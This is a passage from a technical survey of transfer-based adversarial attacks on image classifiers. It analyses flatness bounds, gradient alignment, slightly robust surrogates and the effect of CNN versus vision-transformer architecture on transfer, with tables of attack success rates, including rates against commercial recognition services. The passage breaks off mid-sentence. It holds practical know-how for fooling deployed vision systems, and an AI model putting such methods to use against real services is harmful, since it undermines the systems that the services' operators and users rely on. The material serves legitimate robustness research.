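In the simplest version of the theorem, losses lie between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the largest difference in risk between the two populations for any image that fools the surrogates. I-FGSM fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and ViT on 7.5%, so for most photographs there is an image that fools ResNet-50 but not ViT. If this pair is at all typical of the two populations, $D$ is close to 1, so the bound allows complete failure on the target and can't explain why MEF succeeds on ViT two times out of three.

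The error term $e_K$ is also a problem. For images with 268,203 values, 200 surrogates and a radius $\rho$ equal to the perturbation budget, it is about 15, although the risk can't exceed 1. A larger radius makes $e_K$ smaller, but a Euclidean neighbourhood large enough to make it negligible may well include the clean image, on which the attack fails by definition. The theorem also assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from $P_S$, and that one parameter space can represent every architecture.

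Zheng and colleagues based an attack on the bound, DRAP (model-Diversity-compatible Reverse Adversarial Perturbation). To reduce the discrepancy, they start from five networks: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a ViT-B, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT. They fine-tune each for 40 epochs at a high constant learning rate and save it after every epoch, much as LGV does. This gives 200 surrogates, though snapshots of the same network are hardly independent. DRAP attacks the surrogates one at a time and, unlike the original RAP, computes a separate worst-case shift for each.

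These are the average success rates (in %) with a budget of 4, for standard targets:

| Attack | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer-type targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 5 | 55.1 | 23.2 |
| RAP | 5 | 45.2 | 19.5 |
| MEF | 5 | 54.6 | 24.3 |
| CWA | 5 | 59.6 | 25.3 |
| PGN | 5 | 66.1 | 27.1 |
| DRAP | 200 | 80.3 | 42.6 |
| SIA | 5 | 82.9 | 49.2 |

DRAP more than doubles RAP's success rate on transformers, and Zheng and colleagues report that flatness and diversity both contribute. However, SIA, which transforms blocks of the image at random and has no flatness term, does better on both groups with only five surrogates. DRAP does better on adversarially trained targets. On one such WideResNet, its success rate is 34.3%, compared with 23.1% for SIA and 32.5% for CWA.

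The other flatness attacks barely improve on momentum in this table. MEF leads MI-FGSM by about one point on transformers, compared with 54 points on ViT in the benchmark. Part of the reason may be that MEF and PGN overfitted because they ran for 200 iterations, while Zheng and colleagues stopped MI-FGSM and CWA after ten because more made them worse. The smaller budget and more varied surrogates could also reduce the benefit of flatness.

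### Flat regions that mislead

In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) derived an earlier bound and concluded from it that greater flatness doesn't guarantee better transfer. For example, if the surrogate gives the correct label of a clean photograph a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001 and its gradient is tiny, so the image lies in a very flat region that is useless to an attacker. Flatness helps only where the loss is high on both the surrogate and the target.

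Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that attacks can also misidentify flat regions. They distinguish zeroth-order flatness, where the loss changes little in the neighbourhood, from first-order flatness, where the gradient stays small throughout it. RAP seeks zeroth-order flatness and can get stuck in a poor region if its radius or search steps are too small. PGN seeks first-order flatness and can settle on a small plateau surrounded by steep drops, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack penalises a weighted sum of both measures and samples the neighbourhood more widely. They report that it beats six earlier attacks and works on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service.

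The diagnosis is plausible, but the problem seems to be PGN's sampling, not the definition of first-order flatness. Within a ball of radius $\rho$, the loss can't change by more than $\rho$ times the largest gradient in the ball. If that gradient is small, the loss can't drop steeply inside the ball, and penalising the change in loss as well would be redundant. PGN can miss a steep drop because it samples only 20 random points in a space with 268,203 dimensions, or because the drop lies outside the neighbourhood. Using an inner loop like RAP's to search for the largest gradient instead of the lowest loss would test whether PGN's plateaus are as deceptive as Zhang and colleagues suspect.

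## Gradient alignment and the training of the surrogate

Flatness helps an attacker only if the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's. The angle between the two models' gradients is a simple measure of this resemblance, and the attacker can change it by training the surrogate differently.

### What the angle and the curvature do

Let $g_F$ and $g_G$ be the gradients of the surrogate and the target at the clean image, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If the attacker takes one step of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ along $g_F$, the target's loss rises to first order by

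$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_F\cdot g_G}{\|g_F\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g_G\|\cos\theta .$$

With access to the target, the attacker could have raised the target's loss by $\varepsilon\|g_G\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. For a sign attack, this share depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each pixel value weighted by the size of the target's gradient there.

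Suppose an image consists of only two pixel values, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (5, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 15/25 = 0.6. A step of length 1 along the surrogate's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and it raises the target's loss by 3, compared with 5 for a step of the same length along the target's own gradient.

Curvature matters because an iterative attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient after each step. If the step is split in two, and the first component of the surrogate's gradient falls by 10 for every unit the image moves in that direction, then after the first half step the image is at (0.3, 0.4) and the gradient is (0, 4), perpendicular to the target's. The second half step adds nothing to the target's loss, so the loss rises by only 1.5 in total. If the component fell by 1 per unit, the target's loss would rise by 2.9. A smooth surrogate, meaning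 one whose input gradient changes slowly, therefore preserves the initial alignment. The target's curvature adds a further term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_G\,\delta$ for a perturbation $\delta$ and Hessian $H_G$, which can be positive or negative.

Real networks are much less aligned than this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured an average cosine of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which is an angle of about 82 degrees. This is still well above chance, because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and the cosine between random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 0.018 in magnitude. A seventh of the white-box effect is apparently enough to fool the target on most images, since PGD on the ResNet-18 with a budget of 8 fools the VGG-16 on 71.4% of them.

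### Bounds on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turned this picture into bounds on the probability $P$ that a targeted attack transfers. Both models must classify the clean image correctly, and both must give the perturbed one the attacker's label. Their lower bound is

$$P\ge(1-\alpha)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}} .$$

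The attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' ordinary error rates. $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between their gradients over all images and labels. The square root is the distance between two unit vectors with that cosine. $c_F$ and $c_G$ depend on how much the attack changes each model's loss relative to the size of its gradient, with a correction for curvature.

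The upper bound is

$$P\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on a clean image, and $B$ is the largest gradient size. $\overline S$ is the highest cosine. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast either gradient can change, so a smaller $\beta$ means smoother models. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. The square root here is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, because the direction that best serves both models lies halfway between them.

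More similar gradients raise both the lower and upper bounds on transferability, while smoother models raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one. Smoothness therefore makes transfer depend more closely on gradient similarity, which helps the attacker only if the gradients are similar enough. Yang and colleagues trained smooth models with perpendicular gradients to prevent transfer between members of a defensive ensemble, whereas an attacker wants a smooth surrogate whose gradients align with the target's.

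In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 50.5% for the full method, which also trained for smoothness. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect on transfer, because smoothing a network also makes it harder to attack directly.

The lower bound rises with gradient similarity but doesn't give a useful estimate of transferability. If $c_G$ is small, as Yang and colleagues argue, the bound can't exceed about $1-\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$, even for a perfect attack on perfectly accurate models. That value is positive only if the cosine similarity between the models' gradients is above 0.5 for every image and label, and the measured similarity between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 averaged 0.141.

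### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbation within a training budget:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{train}}\mathcal{L}(f_w(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The training budget $\varepsilon_{train}$ is separate from the attacker's perturbation budget. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, took ResNet-50 surrogates trained with different Euclidean budgets and ran targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16 and 300 iterations. These are their success rates (in %):

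| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions, without ImageNet's labels. Both transformers are almost immune to targeted perturbations made on the ordinary ResNet-50. For both, the most effective surrogate is more robust than the one that works best against the convolutional targets.

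Springer and colleagues also changed each image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a chosen second image, then compared the target's responses to the two images. With a ViT target, the cosine similarity between these responses rose from 0.066 for an ordinary surrogate to 0.206 for surrogates with training budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, then fell to 0.086 for a budget of 5. They suspect that a very robust surrogate does not use some brittle features that ordinary targets still use, so an attack made on that surrogate does not change those features. Consistent with this, attacks on adversarially trained targets kept improving as the surrogate became more robust.

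Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in untargeted attacks, using ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their training budgets ran from 0.01 to 1 and from 0.05 to 5, again in Euclidean length. They trained each surrogate with three random seeds and attacked four other convolutional networks. They also sent the ImageNette images to three commercial recognition services, with these success rates (in %):

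| Service | Perturbation budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 8 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Baidu | 8 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Alibaba | 8 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| AWS | 16 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu | 16 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba | 16 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The slightly robust surrogate is best in every row. The very robust one is worse than the ordinary surrogate on all three services at a perturbation budget of 8, but roughly equal or better at 16.

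### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the targets'. Near a clean image that the model fits well, the first-order term of the loss is close to zero, so the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma\varepsilon_{train}^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Adversarial training penalises this rise and therefore makes the model smoother. In their measurements, $\sigma$ dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling slowly. Transfer improves as long as the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity.

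This also explains why the perturbation budget matters. A surrogate's gradient at the clean image is a poorer guide to the loss further away, especially when the loss curves sharply, so smoothness should matter more at larger budgets. Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, with VGG-16 as the target, the correlation between success and smoothness rose from 0.61 at a budget of 4 to 0.77 at 16, while the correlation between success and gradient similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Together, smoothness and gradient similarity accounted for 77–92% of the variation in success on CIFAR-10 and 69–85% on ImageNette. These are correlations between surrogates that differ in many other ways, but they are strong and change with the budget as predicted.

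Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity falls because the surrogate has learned from a different distribution of images than the target. They tested this with four kinds of data augmentation, all of which reduced similarity to some degree and generally made transfer worse. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes the labels, was the most harmful. At its strongest setting, it raised the surrogate's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 95.9%, but with a perturbation budget of 8 it cut the attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 19.5%.

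The usual recipe for training ViTs relies on heavy augmentation, which might be one reason why some of them make poor surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ViT-B/16 with one trained by SAM, the flatness method of the previous section. The SAM model is less accurate, at 80.2% compared with 84.5%, but PGD on it fools six convolutional targets 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 38.9% for the standard model. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the models differ in data and augmentation as well as optimiser. The standard model was pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned with augmentation, whereas the SAM model was trained from scratch.

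One recommendation is to train the surrogate with both sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seems to preserve gradient similarity, and a penalty on how fast the logits change with the pixels, which improves smoothness. On ImageNette with a perturbation budget of 8, the attack success rate on VGG-16 was 28.7% with an ordinary surrogate, 58.7% with SAM, 68.5% with the penalty and 76.6% with both. The attacker can train the surrogate this way without access to the target, which would be needed to measure gradient similarity.

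### Robust surrogates without the fall

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report a simpler picture, in which adversarially trained models are the better surrogates for both CNNs and ViTs. They trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2 on the 255 scale. For the transfer tests they used four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The attack was MIG, which replaces the gradient in MI-FGSM with an attribution computed over 20 darkened copies of the image, and the perturbation budget was 16. The table gives the targets' remaining accuracy (in %), so lower numbers mean better transfer:

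| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Attacks made on the three convolutional surrogates reduced a standard ViT-B/16's accuracy to an average of 52.4% when the surrogates had ordinary training and 34.7% when they had adversarial training. With the ViT-Tiny surrogate, switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowered the average accuracy across all eight ordinary targets from 40.2% to 34.9%.

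The advantage reverses in five of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target, and in three of those five the surrogate and target come from the same family. For example, noise from an ordinary ViT-Tiny reduces ViT-B/16's accuracy to 33.9%, while noise from a robust one reduces it to only 39.5%. In a fourth pair, the target, MobileNetV3, uses parts of the design of the surrogate's family. This fits the trade-off well, because closely related networks probably have similar gradients already, so adversarial training has more similarity to destroy.

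These results don't really conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Awad and colleagues tested only one training budget and so can't show a rise or a fall. Their training budget of 2 isn't obviously tiny. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 2 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 3 on a scale of 0 to 1, towards the upper end of the range that Zhang and colleagues tried, although the two kinds of budget allow differently shaped perturbations. But Awad and colleagues attacked with a perturbation budget of 16, and at that budget even the most robust surrogate in the tests on commercial services did about as well as the ordinary one or better. Half of their targets were also adversarially trained, and Springer and colleagues saw no fall against such targets. Running the same 32 pairs with several training budgets, and with perturbation budgets of 4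 and 8 as well as 16, would settle most of the remaining questions.

The trade-off is well supported among convolutional networks, but the only evidence that it extends to ViTs is attack success rates. None of these experiments measures the angle between the gradients of a CNN and a ViT.

### Matching the gradient to the data

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) took a different route in *Toward Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. An image that no longer looks like a typical member of its class, statistically speaking, should be hard for any classifier to label correctly. Their Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) therefore fine-tunes the surrogate until its gradient points along the class's data distribution:

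$$\nabla_x\log p_w(y\mid x)\approx\nabla_x\log p_{data}(x\mid y)$$

The right-hand side depends on the data, not on any model. Following the gradient downhill moves the image away from its class, which should reduce a ViT's accuracy as much as a ResNet's.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA's fine-tuned ResNet-50 reaches 75.3% on ViT, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50. DRA's result is well above BSR's but below OPS's. DRA does most of its computation once, during fine-tuning, rather than for each image.

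Whether the match with the data distribution is what helps is less clear. Nobody knows $p_{data}$, but score matching, the standard technique for this problem, replaces the distance to its gradient with a loss that contains only the model's own gradient $s=\nabla_x\log p_w(y\mid x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|s\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x s)\Big]$$

The left term penalises large input gradients, much like the regularisers that Zhang and colleagues found to improve transfer. Fine-tuning the same ResNet-50 with that term alone would show how much of DRA's gain comes from smoothness.

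### Self-supervised ViTs as surrogates

A surrogate doesn't need to be trained with labels. DINO trains a ViT to give matching outputs for different views of one image, and MAE trains it to reconstruct hidden patches. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, attack both at once. Their method, dSVA, trains a generator network for one pass over ImageNet. The generator then produces the perturbation for a new image without iterating.

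The generator learns to make the surrogates' internal features for the perturbed image as different as possible from those for the clean one. It uses the keys in DINO and the queries in MAE, both from the second-to-last block, and gives more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token. These are the fooling rates (in %) with a perturbation budget of 10:

| Attack | Surrogate | Six CNNs | Swin-B | PiT-B | Visformer |
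|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | supervised ViT | 43.1 | 49.7 | 42.9 | 47.3 |
| ATT | supervised ViT | 51.7 | 59.1 | 51.1 | 58.8 |
| CDA | supervised ViT | 84.7 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.1 |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 72.7 |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4 | 47.4 | 33.6 | 63.3 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 81.4 |

CDA, an older generator-based attack, already nearly doubles MI-FGSM's rate on the CNNs with an ordinary supervised ViT as the surrogate. Most of dSVA's lead over the iterative attacks therefore seems to come from the generator. With both self-supervised surrogates, dSVA beats CDA by seven points on the CNNs but trails it by two on Swin-B and nine on PiT-B. With only one of these surrogates, dSVA trails CDA in every column.

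Wu, Tan and colleagues conclude that supervised surrogates limit attacks on features. In their ablation, DINO and MAE beat a supervised ViT on every target when they applied dSVA to all three. But they designed dSVA around self-supervised features, and CDA gets better results from the supervised model than dSVA does. The safer conclusion is that DINO and MAE complement each other, so dSVA is partly an ensemble attack.

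### Inverse distillation

Inverse knowledge distillation (IKD) leaves the surrogate alone and changes the loss. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, record the surrogate's class probabilities $p$ for the clean image and then push its probabilities $q$ for the perturbed image away from them, by maximising

$$-\log q_y+\gamma\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

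They report consistent gains on CNNs, ViTs and defended models, at almost no extra cost.

Since $p$ is fixed, the IKD objective equals, up to a constant, $(1+\gamma)$ times the ordinary cross-entropy with a softened label, $(e_y+\gamma p)/(1+\gamma)$, where $e_y$ puts all the weight on the correct class. MI-FGSM normalises the gradient, so the factor $(1+\gamma)$ has no effect. If the surrogate gives the correct class 0.9 and a similar breed of dog 0.08, then with $\gamma=1$ the attack pushes down the correct class with weight 0.95 and the similar breed with weight 0.04. If the surrogate gives the correct class 0.999, IKD is almost the same as the ordinary attack. Any benefit must therefore come mostly from images on which the surrogate was uncertain, and splitting the results by the surrogate's confidence would be an easy way to check this.

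Wu, Sun and colleagues also prove that the directions to which the surrogate is most sensitive overlap with those of the target. The proof assumes that the two models respond similarly enough to small changes to the image. For a ResNet and a ViT, this assumption covers most of what needs explaining.

### What a published robust model gives away

A company that publishes an adversarially trained model may give attackers a better surrogate than an ordinary model would. In tests by Awad and colleagues, robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by a further six points on average and that of other robust models by 35. Robust models are thus the most exposed to these attacks, perhaps because adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same features. Awad and colleagues recommend that robustness evaluations also test how well attacks crafted on a model transfer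 to others.

The 35-point figure was measured with a perturbation budget eight times the one the target models were trained to withstand. A white-box attack with a budget of only 5 already reduces these models' accuracy to 3–13%. The experiment therefore shows that robust models lose an incidental protection against large perturbations, not that transfer attacks defeat them within the range they were trained for.

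Withholding one more robust model would probably achieve little, because attackers can download one or, with enough computing power, train their own. Springer and colleagues ran their ImageNet attacks with publicly available robust ResNet-50s. Publishing a robust model seems riskier when a deployed model shares its architecture, data and adversarial training. In tests by Awad and colleagues, perturbations made on a robust ViT-Tiny reduced the accuracy of a robust ViT-B/16 from 68.2% to 6.9%, while those made on the three robust CNNs reduced it to between 16.8% and 21.5%.

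## Inductive bias and transfer between architectures

A surrogate's architecture, like its training, may affect which features it relies on. The usual explanation for poor transfer between CNNs and ViTs is that each family relies partly on features that the other makes little use of. Models trained on the same photographs learn many of the same predictive features, and noise that disturbs a shared feature should fool every model that uses it. But locality and weight sharing make some features easy for a CNN to learn, while global attention makes others easy for a ViT.

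This explanation is loose enough to fit any result, because high transfer can always be attributed to shared features and low transfer to different inductive biases. It becomes testable if it also claims that architecture determines which features a model uses. Perturbations should then transfer better within an architecture family than between families, with hybrids falling in between. Two models with the same architecture should also share most of their weaknesses, even if they were trained differently.

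### Useful features that people can't see

The idea of shared features goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small perturbation:

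$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with noise that people don't notice.

Ilyas et al. (2019) perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. An image that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the visible content was unrelated to the new labels, the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. In a stricter version, every image of a given class, such as dogs, got the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers.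 The new network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained several architectures on the stricter dataset, using noise from a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from this noise. This links transfer to shared features, but all these architectures were convolutional. Training a ViT on noise from a CNN, and a CNN on noise from a ViT, would measure how much the two families' features overlap.

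Some adversarial noise contains no such features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and networks trained on them did not generalise to real images. The noise from an ordinary attack is presumably a mixture of shared features and quirks of the surrogate.

An attacker could improve transfer by perturbing only the features that the surrogate and target share. Suppose a CNN surrogate and a ViT target both judge an image by three features that the attacker can change independently. The CNN gives them weights of 2, 3 and 0, and the ViT gives them 2, 0 and 3. A step of length 1 along the CNN's gradient changes the features by $(2,3,0)/\sqrt{13}$. This raises the CNN's loss by $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$ but the ViT's by only $4/\sqrt{13}\approx1.1$, which is 31% of what a white-box attack on the ViT would achieve. If the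 attacker puts the whole step into the shared feature instead, both losses rise by 2, which is a smaller increase for the CNN but 55% of the white-box effect on the ViT.

### Transfer between ViTs, BiT models and ResNets

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* measures transfer between three families. Besides ViTs and ordinary ResNets, it includes BiT ("Big Transfer") models. These are modified ResNets that, like the standard ViTs, start with pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than ImageNet. For every pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on one model with a budget of about 16, and recorded the best of the three success rates on the other. Averaging the published ImageNet results by family gives these rates (in %), leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself:

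| Surrogates | ViT targets | BiT targets | ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ViTs | 59 | 33 | 37 |
| Two BiT models | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| Two ResNets | 24 | 40 | 88 |

In each row, transfer is highest within the surrogate's own family, as the explanation predicts. But the BiT results don't fit the idea that convolution is what matters. Noise from the smaller BiT model, a modified ResNet-50, fools ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, while noise from ViT-B/16, a plain transformer, fools it 44.0% of the time. Large-scale pretraining doesn't create a shared weakness either, since BiT noise fools ViTs only about one time in ten.

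Transfer rates between ViTs also vary widely around their average. ViT-L/16, a larger model than ViT-B/16 with the same patch size, has one version for 224-by-224-pixel images and another for 512-by-512. Noise from the 224-pixel version fools ViT-B/16 90.9% of the time, but noise from the 512-pixel version does so only 28.0% of the time, even though the two versions have practically identical architectures. The rates probably differ because the larger image has to be shrunk before ViT-B/16 can process it, which averages out fine noise. A low rate in such a matrix can therefore be due to image size alone rather than to the features the models use.

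### Hybrids and the patch grid

Tests of TGR by Zhang and colleagues include several designs that mix the two families. ConViT has attention layers that start out imitating convolutions, but can learn to attend globally. LeViT passes the image through a few convolutional layers first and then shrinks its grid of tokens in stages. Visformer and PiT, whose grids also shrink, borrow from CNNs as well. These are the success rates (in %) for MI-FGSM with a budget of 16, with the four standard CNNs averaged:

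| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | CaiT-S/24 | ConViT-B | PiT-B | LeViT-256 | Visformer-S | Four CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 64.3 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 29.0 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.9 | 90.2 | – | 88.5 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 43.7 |
| PiT-B | 24.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 37.8 | – | 38.3 | 44.5 | 32.0 |
| Visformer-S | 28.1 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 49.4 | – | 40.8 |

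Attacks made on ViT-B/16 succeed about 65% of the time on DeiT, CaiT and ConViT, 35% on PiT, LeViT and Visformer, and 29% on the CNNs. The order is the same when CaiT is the surrogate. So for attacks made on plain transformers, PiT, LeViT and Visformer fall between the other transformer targets and the CNNs. But perturbations made on Visformer fool the CNNs more often than they fool ViT-B/16 or DeiT.

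Despite its convolutional initialisation, ConViT behaves almost exactly like DeiT in transfer attacks, while PiT, which uses global attention throughout, behaves like the hybrids with more convolution. This suggests that locality isn't what separates the two groups. ViT, DeiT, CaiT and ConViT all cut the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keep the same grid of tokens to the end. PiT, LeViT and Visformer do neither, so either the separate patches or the unchanging grid could be the relevant trait that the first four share.

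MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, two networks without attention, help to separate these possibilities. Like Vision Transformers, they divide the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, but they exchange information between patches through ordinary learned layers. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang and colleagues attacked both with GI-MI, a version of MI-FGSM that builds up momentum before the attack begins. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded against MLP-Mixer 89.8% of the time and ResMLP 96.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.0% on four CNNs. With Swin, a transformer that starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the rates were only 67.2% and 69.3%, compared with 61.8% on the CNNs.

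Perturbations made on ViT transfer especially well to patch-based networks without attention, while those made on Swin transfer much less well. The shared weakness probably has more to do with how these networks divide the image into patches than with self-attention. An easy test would be to shift the adversarial images by eight pixels, half a patch, before running the target model on them. If the attack success rate dropped sharply on DeiT and MLP-Mixer but not on LeViT or the CNNs, that would indicate that the perturbations depend on the position of the patches.

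Hybrids can also make useful surrogates. On CIFAR-10, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* includes R50-ViT, which combines ResNet layers with a transformer. Noise made on R50-ViT fools ordinary ResNets 28% of the time on average, compared with 16% for noise made on pure ViTs. It also fools the BiT models more often (60% compared with 50%), but pure ViTs less often (50% compared with 73%). As a target, R50-ViT behaves more like the ViTs. Noise from ViTs fools it 29% of the time, while noise from the BiT models and ResNets does so less than 10% of the time.

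The choice of attack can change the ranking of surrogates. Under MI-FGSM, CaiT noise fools the four CNNs more often than Visformer or PiT noise does, although CaiT has the least in common with a CNN. Under TGR, PiT leads with 68.0%, followed by Visformer with 62.2%, CaiT with 54.0% and ViT-B/16 with 42.7%. This order fits the explanation much better. Perhaps plain MI-FGSM doesn't use many of the features that the hybrids share with CNNs. But we can't determine from a transfer matrix made with a single attack whether two models share few features or the attack missed them.

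### The same architecture with different training

Adversarial noise made on CaiT fools DeiT-B 90.2% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 70.9%. DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture, so architecture is unlikely to explain the gap.

The standard ViT-B/16 and DeiT are trained very differently. ViT-B/16 is pretrained on ImageNet-21k, about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. DeiT learns from ImageNet alone, with heavy data augmentation, and one version also learns from the predictions of a CNN, a technique called distillation. CaiT's training recipe builds on DeiT's. ConViT uses DeiT's recipe without the distillation, and perturbations made on CaiT still fool it 88.5% of the time, so distillation from a CNN isn't necessary for such a high transfer rate.

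Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, with a perturbation budget of 8. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled CaiT and ConViT 90.8% of the time each, but fooled ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture as DeiT-B, only 65.0% of the time. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, it fooled DeiT-B 51.2% of the time, slightly less often than CaiT or ConViT. Attacks transferred less well to Visformer than between DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, succeeding 51.2% of the time from DeiT-B and 23.1% from ViT-B/16. But neither surrogate's attacks transferred better to the model with the same architecture than to CaiT or ConViT.

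Some of the difference is because ViT-B/16 is harder to fool in general. In the table above, noise from PiT and Visformer also fools it about nine points less often than it fools DeiT-B. That might account for roughly half of the 19-point gap for noise from CaiT, though point gaps at such different success rates aren't strictly comparable. The rest probably comes from the training recipe.

Architecture still affects transfer when the training recipe is similar. PiT, LeViT and Visformer were also trained on ImageNet alone, with recipes close to DeiT's, but perturbations made on CaiT fool these three only about 55% of the time. In these tests, changing the training lowers transfer from about 90% to 71%, and changing to a design with a shrinking token grid lowers it to 55%. Since training also affects transfer, the claim that architecture decides which features a model uses is too strong.

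ViT-B/16 is the hardest standard target in the 2026 benchmark, but some of its resistance to noise from CNNs may therefore come from ImageNet-21k or the fine-tuning rather than its architecture. Comparing attacks from ResNet-50 on DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 would give a first answer. It would be better still to train the same ViT and the same ResNet with both recipes, using several random seeds, and compare all the pairs.

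### Why the two directions differ

Noise transfers better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. Zhang and colleagues found this for their own attack, AFA, and for all six attacks they compared it with in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. These are four of the seven (success rates in %):

| Attack | Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 20.4 | 66.6 |
| RAP | 23.7 | 73.5 |
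| PGN | 50.7 | 79.8 |
| AFA | 56.7 | 84.1 |

They suggest that CNNs and transformers extract information differently. It's tempting to go further and conclude that a ViT uses most of a CNN's features as well as some of its own, so that an attack on the ViT also covers the CNN. But the asymmetry doesn't require this. Suppose the success rate from model $i$ to model $j$ is

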